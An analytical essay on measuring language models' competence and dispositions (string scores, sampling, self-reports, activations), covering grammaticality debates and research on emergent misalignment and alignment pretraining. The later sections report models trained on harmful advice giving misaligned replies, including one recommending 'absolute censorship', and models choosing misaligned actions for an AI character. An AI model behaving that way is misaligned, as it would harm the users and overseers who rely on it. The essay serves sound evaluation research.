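Guessing may explain some of the result for digit patterns. A model that doesn't know an answer can pick it from a list by luck but will almost never write it by luck. With four options, a model that knows 10% of the answers would write 10% correctly and pick 32.5% correctly, while one that knows 80% would write 80% and pick 85%. Hu and Frank measure the gap as a difference in log-odds, which would be 1.47 for the weaker model and 0.35 for the stronger one. The stronger model's gap is smaller even though neither model has trouble with the format.

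The other two significant results don't have this problem, because guessing gives 50% in both grammar formats and the last-word task has no list to guess from. The last-word result is therefore the strongest evidence that demanding formats hurt smaller models more. The grammar result also supports this but only just reaches significance.

The trick questions show that a less demanding format can also overestimate a model's ability. In one of them, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The smallest models scored the correct answers slightly above the tempting ones, which counts as success in the easier format. But they scored other, stranger answers above both, so they probably hadn't ruled out the tempting answers by reasoning. The larger models scored the tempting answers well above the correct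 ones.

Choosing from a list isn't always easier than generating an answer. GPT-4, for example, usually failed to pick the right summary when the alternatives were subtly wrong. Hu and Frank suggest that such results come from deliberately difficult options.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

In December 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada published an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which they asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical. The models were often wrong, gave unstable answers and tended to answer "yes".

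In 2024, Hu, Mahowald and three co-authors published a reanalysis in the same journal. They turned the test materials into minimal pairs and compared string probabilities instead of asking the models for judgments. (Hu and Frank's second set of grammar pairs came from this work.) The models tended to assign a higher probability to the sentence in each pair that people accept, and the researchers concluded that the models' preferences align with human judgments.

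Leivada and her co-authors replied that this held people and models to different standards. They point out, in a 2024 text that Hu and colleagues quote, that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative, so a model that needs a comparison differs from people in that respect. They argue that if string probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

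Hu and colleagues answer that no such threshold should exist, even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly, because a string's probability also depends on how common its message is. Suppose people express message A once in a million sentences and message B once in ten billion. Suppose also that they make a particular error in one of every hundred attempts at either message. The faulty version of A then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸, and the correct version of B about 10⁻¹⁰. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct version of B will also accept the faulty version of A.

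GPT-2, for example, assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. Hu and colleagues also tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they had predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and differences in log-probability within pairs matched differences in human ratings. Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from different pairs overlapped heavily in probability.

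This is a good answer to the demand for a threshold, but it doesn't address part of the objection. People can usually tell whether a single sentence is grammatical, and string probability alone can't show that. If models can also tell, the evidence has to come from a measure other than string probability.

Prompted judgments are the obvious candidate for a matched test of people and models, and they have improved since 2023. On BLiMP, the yes/no answers of the post-trained Llama 3 70B were about as accurate as people's. But Ide and colleagues scored the model by comparing its answers for the two sentences in each pair. In a fully matched test, people and models would accept or reject the same single sentences after the same instructions and examples.

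Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked whether ungrammatical sentences produce a distinctive pattern of surprisal in language models. They compared 50 ordinary sentences with altered versions and measured the increase in surprisal in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For "John was craving a glass of cold water", the altered endings were "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" and "cold laptops". They reasoned that if surprisal tracks grammar, the scrambled "water cold" should stand out.

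It did not. Strange but grammatical endings like "cold tears" raised surprisal by a similar amount, and impossible ones like "cold laptops" raised it more. Leivada and colleagues compare the mistake of inferring bad grammar from surprisal to seeing a diner look disgusted and concluding that the food has too much salt, when too much oregano would have caused the same look.

This result shows that a high surprisal doesn't reveal its cause, but not that the models fail to distinguish bad grammar from nonsense. Hu and colleagues' formula also predicts a very low probability for "cold laptops", because almost nobody would want to express that message. A network can represent two problems separately even when they have the same effect on a total score. Researchers can at least use a prompt to ask about them separately. Hu and Levy give the example of asking which of two sentences is more plausible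 but less well formed, which would be hard to translate into string probabilities.

### Production and comprehension

Task demands can explain why prompted judgments do worse than string scores, and why the gap shrinks in larger models. They can't explain why prompts sometimes do better, as forced choice did by a large margin in Pasternak's tests of emphasis with the larger Gemma 4 models. Pasternak proposes that string scores test how a model produces text, while prompts test how it interprets text. A model has to do both, and the two abilities can differ, much as people can understand sentences they would never say.

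Pasternak argues that the knowledge a model uses to read a sentence need not be the same as the knowledge it uses to write one. He starts from Song and colleagues' finding that models' judgments show no special access to their own string probabilities. That finding could suggest that the judgments draw on factual knowledge about language, comparable to knowing a recipe or a chess opening, and that string probabilities are the better guide to linguistic competence. But if models use different knowledge for reading and writing, neither judgments nor string probabilities are the true measure of competence, and researchers need both.

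The division can't be complete, because a model has to process the earlier words of a sentence as input to score the last one, and it has to produce "A" or "B" to answer a forced choice. The model uses the same weights for both. Pasternak notes that prompts also differ from string scores in requiring an explicit judgment. His experiments changed both factors at once, so they can't show which one mattered.

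Post-training made Gemma 4 31B's string scores on grammar much less accurate but its yes/no answers more accurate, which suggests that the two abilities can change independently. However, the model may have kept its knowledge of grammar while string scores became a worse measure of it. The competence view would gain support if string scores became as accurate as forced choice once researchers subtracted each sentence's score without context from its score in context, because a single body of knowledge could then explain both results.

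Pasternak suggests testing other kinds of text that models rarely write, such as nonstandard dialects and obvious falsehoods, and using tasks other than questions about language, such as writing code. A more direct test would give the model a sentence with the emphasis marked in capitals, without asking for a judgment. "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" implies that nobody else got a book from her, whereas "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" implies that the teacher got nothing else. A researcher could compare the probability of "Nobody else got one" after each version. The model would have to interpret the emphasis, but not produce it or answer a question about it.

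If Gemma 4 did as well on this test as in the forced choice, while its corrected string scores remained worse, Pasternak's proposal would look more plausible than the competence view. If it did well only when a prompt asked for a judgment, the explanation based on factual knowledge would be more likely. The case for two separate abilities would be stronger still if researchers also found the reverse pattern, a construction that a model reliably writes correctly but misunderstands when reading.

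## Which measurement shows what a model is disposed to do

A model may be able to write a convincing threat and still have almost no tendency to write one. The ability is part of its competence, while the tendency is what philosophers call a disposition. Assessing whether a model is safe requires knowing about both. String probabilities, samples, the model's own judgments and its activations could each be proposed as a measure of dispositions, but the argument for each fails for a different reason.

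### Triggers, masks and mimics

A fragile glass breaks when something strikes it. Breaking is the manifestation of its fragility, and the blow is the triggering condition. The glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it.

On the simplest definition, an object has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way when a trigger occurred. Mark Johnston's 1992 paper *How to Speak of the Colors* describes cases where this definition fails. A glass cup with packing inside may survive a blow because the packing masks its fragility, although the glass is as fragile as before. In the reverse case, called mimicking, a gold chalice isn't fragile but would shatter if anyone dropped it, because an angel who dislikes it has decided to shatter it.

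David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that an object has a disposition if it would show the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the triggering cases. This suits language models, whose response to even one prompt is a matter of probability. For a kind of output M and a set of contexts C, the strength of a model's disposition could be written as

D(M, C) = Σ w(c) × P(M | c), summed over the contexts c in C

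The weights w(c) add up to one and reflect how much each context counts. P(M | c) is the probability of an output of kind M in context c, and it depends on both the model and the decoding rule.

Masks and mimics both occur in language models. In the earlier past-tense story, the model gave "are" a probability of 0.03, but top-p sampling always excluded it, so the decoding rule masked the model's disposition to produce the word. A forced choice can mimic a disposition by making a model select an action that it would never have generated on its own.

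### String probability

The argument for scoring is that a model's disposition to write a text is the probability that it writes the text under the relevant conditions. Scoring computes that probability, so it measures the disposition without sampling noise.

The probability a model gives an exact reply in a particular context predicts how often it will produce that reply in that context under unmodified random sampling. Suppose a model gives the reply "I won't do that", including the token that ends the reply, a probability of 0.002. About 2 in every 1,000 sampled replies will consist of exactly these words. If the evaluator leaves out the final token, the score also covers longer replies that start with the same words, such as "I won't do that unless you pay me."

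The argument fails when the behavior of interest, such as refusing, can be worded in countless ways. Two specific replies of 100 tokens might have probabilities of 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻⁶². The first is a hundred times as likely as the second, but together they account for almost none of the model's replies. Their ratio therefore puts no limit on how often the model refuses.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measured both quantities while studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They trained three versions of a small post-trained Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each of nine prompts, they scored one fixed misaligned reply and one fixed aligned reply, and sampled 16 new replies. A positive margin in the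 table means the misaligned reply had the higher average log-probability per token.

| Training data | Average margin | Misaligned samples |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Finance | +0.013 | 50.7% |
| Sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

If both fixed replies were 100 tokens long, the sports model's margin would make the aligned reply about nine times as probable as the misaligned one, yet 42% of that model's samples were misaligned. The sports model also had a lower margin than the medical model but gave misaligned answers slightly more often.

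For each model, harmful training did raise the score of the misaligned reply relative to the aligned one on nine of ten other prompts. Scoring fixed replies may therefore be better for detecting that a tendency has changed than for measuring how strong it is. Three models are too few to tell how closely the change in scores matches the change in the tendency in size, and all the fixed replies came from the medical model.

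### Frequency in samples

Sampling records the behavior directly, in whatever wording the model produces. The observed frequency estimates the disposition, but a model can have a rare tendency that doesn't appear in the sample, just as a glass can be fragile without breaking.

The frequency also depends on the prompts. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the original study of emergent misalignment found a rate of 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Both figures may be accurate, but they describe dispositions with different triggers.

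The measured rate of bad behavior also depends on which replies are counted. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten replies per prompt and had two language models judge them on eight kinds of bad behavior. The study counts refusals as good replies when measuring dangerous content, but excludes them when measuring sycophancy, deception and two other behaviors, because a refusal contains no answer to assess. If 100 coherent replies include 60 refusals and 10 bad answers, the first rule gives a rate of 10% and the second gives 25%.

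This method still relies partly on scoring, because each judge's rating is an average of the numbers it could have written, weighted by their probabilities as the first token. A reply counts as misaligned if its rating is below 30 out of 100, so the measured rate of misalignment depends on that cutoff.

Even a reliable overall rate may not show which disposition a model has. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same rate on the eight original questions could differ widely in which behaviors had increased.

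### The model's own judgments

Asking a model what it would do takes little compute and could reveal behavior that rarely appears in samples. Relying on the answers means assuming that a model's reports about itself depend on the same tendencies as its behavior. The evidence for this was mixed even for models trained specifically to predict their own behavior.

An experiment on instilled beliefs gives another reason for caution. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to react to everyday events as if the models were, for example, incapable or unlovable. The models' preferences among written replies shifted toward the particular belief behind the reactions. Their ratings on standard questionnaires about self-esteem, loneliness and confidence in their abilities became more positive or negative overall,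 but didn't clearly distinguish between the beliefs.

Even this result depended on how the researchers measured the models' ratings. When they used the probability of each rating, the questionnaire that matched the trained belief changed most in only one of the three belief pairs for Qwen3-8B, and in none for Llama 3.1 8B. When they used another likelihood-based method, which they added later, that questionnaire changed most in two of the three pairs for each model.

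Self-reports are even harder to interpret in a base model. If someone asks it "Are you honest?", it answers as whichever character the preceding text suggests, and a dishonest character, such as a con artist in a novel, would also say yes.

### Internal activations

A glass is fragile because of the way its atoms bond, and many philosophers call such an underlying property the basis of a disposition. A model's dispositions also have a basis, in its weights and the activations they produce, so one could look for them there. An advantage of examining activations is that no decoding rule can mask them.

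Finding a pattern in a model's activations doesn't show which behavior the pattern produces. Haseeb and Tahir computed the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned replies, and they warn that this difference may partly reflect the replies' style or content. A probe may also partly detect style or content.

Changing the activations is a better test. Haseeb and Tahir picked out five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in each model and replaced their outputs with those of the same heads in the original model. The share of misaligned samples fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect. The five heads therefore help cause the behavior, at least on these nine prompts. But the researchers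 needed samples to show this, so the activations didn't replace the behavioral test.

Activations may also be better evidence of what a model could become than of what it does now. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) related a measure of distance in base models' activations to how malicious the models' replies to various prompts were after harmful training. The same measure had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how malicious the base models' own replies were. A base model may therefore be disposed to acquire a tendency that it doesn't yet have. Differences in how open-ended the prompts were could explain part of the pattern for three of the training sets.

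### One disposition or one per context

A base model can continue a villain's speech, a doctor's notes or an assistant's reply, each in a different voice. One could describe this as a single disposition to continue any text much as similar text continues in the training data, or as a separate disposition for every context.

A model's likelihood scores and its generated text both come from the same weights. Those weights determine one function, which takes a context and returns a distribution over continuations. Any claim about what the model tends to do is a claim about that function's outputs for some contexts. A claim that a base model is deceptive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the contexts, just as a claim that a substance is soluble must specify the liquid.

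Suppose a base model writes a threat in 40% of its continuations of a villain's speech and in 0.1% of its continuations of an assistant's reply. If 1% of the contexts are villains' speeches and the rest are assistants' replies, the overall rate is about 0.5%. If half are villains' speeches, it is about 20%. The two rates differ only because of the weights w(c), which depend on the people who use the model.

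Post-training gives a model a default voice, so it is more natural to talk about the model's own dispositions, but its answers still depend on context. On the two-option questions about AI safety that Tice and colleagues used, Llama 2 7B picked the misaligned action 44% of the time with no system prompt, 30% when told it was an AI assistant, and 19% when told it was a helpful, honest and harmless one. GPT-5.2 picked it less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned model would choose.

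In the last case, GPT-5.2 was answering a question about another system. With a base model, it is hard to separate predicting a behavior from producing it. If the model writes a story in which an AI lies, it both predicts what the character does and produces the lie. When it chooses "B" from a list, however, it can predict that the character would lie without writing the lie itself.

### Tice and colleagues' base models

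Tice and colleagues tested whether training on text about AI affects how models behave. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AIs made misaligned choices, and in the other's they made aligned ones. The synthetic documents covered the situations in only one of the two sets of test questions.

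| Base model | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The prompts first told the model that it was an artificial intelligence, then described a situation, listed the two actions as A and B, and ended with "Answer: (". For a personality test with similar prompts, an appendix says that the researchers took the letter with the highest log-probability. It doesn't state the rule for the main questions, but it plots the probability of the first option, so the researchers almost certainly used letter probabilities there too. Every question appeared with its options in both orders and in four layouts. The models had also been trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so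 unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain the results.

The 9% figure is more informative than the 45%. A model that picks a letter without regard to the actions will be misaligned exactly half the time when the two orders are averaged. A model could therefore score 45% by ignoring the content of 90% of the questions and picking the aligned action on the rest. An average probability near 50% for the first option would not rule this out, because the preferred letter could vary from question to question. A model that scores 9% must be choosing the aligned action for its content on at least 82% of the questions.

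The experiment is good evidence that documents about AI can change which action a base model chooses for an AI character. The drop from 40% to 6% on new situations shows that the model didn't just memorize answers. However, the documents had the same structure as the questions. They were supposed to describe an AI that took one action and rejected another, and to explain why. The model may have learned how an AI chooses between two stated options without much change in what it writes when given none.

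Other results in the paper suggest the effect was fairly narrow. Adding the aligned documents made little difference to the five broad traits in the personality test, such as agreeableness. Stories about friendly AIs reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did.

A choice rate also can't be read as a rate of behavior. Suppose that when a model continues a situation freely, it takes a particular misaligned action 0.9% of the time, takes a particular aligned action 1.1% of the time and does something else the remaining 98% of the time. If the model is forced to choose between those two actions and the ratio between them stays the same, it will pick the misaligned one 45% of the time.

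Tice and colleagues tested misalignment in free text only after further training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Another model judged the replies to open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. All four models gave misaligned replies, and none did consistently better than the others. One version of the model trained on aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship". The earlier training didn't protect the models against the harmful training, but these results are little evidence of what the models would have written without the harmful advice.

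The researchers have described their measurement in different ways. In a draft from December 2025, Tice and colleagues wrote that their rates reflected "self-report rather than propensities in realistic environments". The later paper says that the rates reflect "propensities rather than execution". Geodesic Research, the group that led the work, made the stronger claim that it had shown how to "bake alignment priors into base models". The models' choices support this claim if a prior means a preference between stated actions for a character described as an AI, but not yet if it means a tendency in everything such a character might do.

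The paper also bears on whether post-training only masks a base model's tendencies. If it does, later training on harmless material might uncover them. The draft reported that this happened, with two of the models returning to their original rates of misaligned choices. The effect disappeared with more data and a slightly different mix, and the researchers wrote that they had mostly been "reading tea leaves". The new result fits the view that post-training changed the tendencies instead of masking them, but it could also mean that this kind of training doesn't uncover them.

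Researchers could extend the main result by letting the four base models continue the same situations without a list of actions, then sorting the samples into aligned, misaligned and neither. They could do this for an AI, a human employee and a fictional robot to find out which characters the documents had changed. Scoring the full text of each action would show whether the preference depends on the letters that label the actions.

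### The study of instilled beliefs

Wu and colleagues took their six beliefs from a theory of depression. The beliefs are that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. They trained ten post-trained models on about 340 short reactions written from one belief at a time. The reactions responded to events such as a late bus and rarely named the belief.

They then used 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice, without having the model generate any text. The main results exclude situations that asked for an immediate reaction or a feeling. The remaining 60 asked for other things, such as an explanation of why an event had happened. In these, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the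 model.

The replies moved toward the specific belief, not just toward a gloomier or more cheerful tone. The trained belief accounted for 46% to 52% of the choices with the right tone, compared with the 33% expected if the three beliefs were equally common. Training on neutral reactions didn't have this effect.

The result is weaker after accounting for the possibility that a model became more likely to write certain sentences in any context. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something." The shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1, and among choices with the right tone, the share matching the trained belief fell to 35.9%, close to chance.

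Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on the situation. The training may mainly have made a certain type of sentence more likely. But a person who feels worthless may also say so unprompted, so the subtraction could remove part of a real disposition. The results are consistent with both possibilities, though they do show that the triggering condition is broader than the situations alone.

Wu and colleagues also report effects on behavior. They trained one version of each model to believe it was capable and another to believe it was incapable, then took factual multiple-choice questions that both versions had answered correctly and added "I don't know" as an option. The versions trained to believe they were incapable gave this option an average probability of 10% to 20%, compared with 3% to 4% for the other versions. The phrase was rare in the training data, so the models are unlikely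 to have been copying it.

These are also scores, normalized over the listed options, so they don't show how often either version would generate "I don't know" when answering freely. If that response averages 10%, a model with greedy decoding might still answer nearly every question. The paper concludes that such training can change whether a model "says what it knows", but this experiment measured what the model scores as likely, not what it generates.

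Among 515 adults who took the questionnaire, those who chose more negative replies also reported more symptoms of depression. But the adults saw all six replies and picked one, whereas the researchers scored each reply separately for the models, without showing them the alternatives. The human results therefore don't validate the researchers' method of scoring replies for the models.

Adding a direction to an untrained model's activations reproduced 30% to 60% of the shift. This supports a common internal cause, but the researchers measured the outcome with the same scores, so any fault in those scores would affect this test too.

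The obvious next step is to let the models reply to the situations and have people identify the beliefs without knowing which model wrote each reply. Nine clinicians had already matched the prepared replies to the intended beliefs 80% of the time. The researchers could start with the 800 answers they sampled from each of six belief-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to check for emergent misalignment. At most one answer per version was misaligned, but nobody has reported whether the answers express the trained beliefs.

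### Choices and free text in base models

Few studies compare a base model's choices with what it writes on questions of values or conduct. An early one, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), tested models on topics such as euthanasia. It used option-letter probabilities to measure their answers to multiple-choice questions and another model to classify the stance of their open-ended answers. The study found that models were fairly consistent between the two formats. Overall, across measures that also covered paraphrases and related questions, base models were more consistent than post-trained ones.

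The second finding may partly come from the consistency measure, a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares whole distributions. In its standard form, the divergence is only 0.007 bits when a model's support for euthanasia falls from 55% to 45%, which reverses its preferred answer, but 0.09 bits when support falls from 90% to 60%, which leaves that answer unchanged. A model with no clear view can therefore look very consistent. Base models often spread their probability more widely, so their higher consistency isn't strong evidence of stable values.

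Base models may not answer questions, so *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* has both base and post-trained models complete sentences. With this test, it found partial emergent misalignment in two base models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base. Comparing such completions with scores for listed actions in the same situations would show whether the scores predict what base models write.

### Whether the right readout depends on the use

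If each readout fails in some cases, one could choose among them by purpose. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot will give dangerous advice should sample replies to realistic prompts, using the decoding settings it will deploy. For a spam filter that compares two labels, scoring the labels is enough. A developer choosing a base model may want to know how well it will perform after post-training, and *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proposes predicting this from how well the base model distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

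On this view, the use determines the contexts, the decoding rule and the kind of output that counts. Once these are fixed, the probability of that output is a fact about the system, and a readout can estimate it well or badly.

Whether a measurement that takes less compute is good enough has to be tested, and the answer can differ between models. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that the correlation between an answer's log-probability and its correctness varied in strength and direction between datasets. On a test of instruction following, the correlation was often strongly negative for base models and slightly positive for post-trained ones. Choosing answers by log-probability could therefore help with an assistant but select bad answers from its base model.

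Choosing a measurement to match a model's use is hardest when that use is unknown, as when a developer publishes a base model's weights. Others can then give the model any prompt, apply any decoding rule and train it further. No single rate can describe its tendencies under all these conditions, but the developer can still report separate rates for several kinds of prompt and several characters the model plays, and state which decoding rule produced them.
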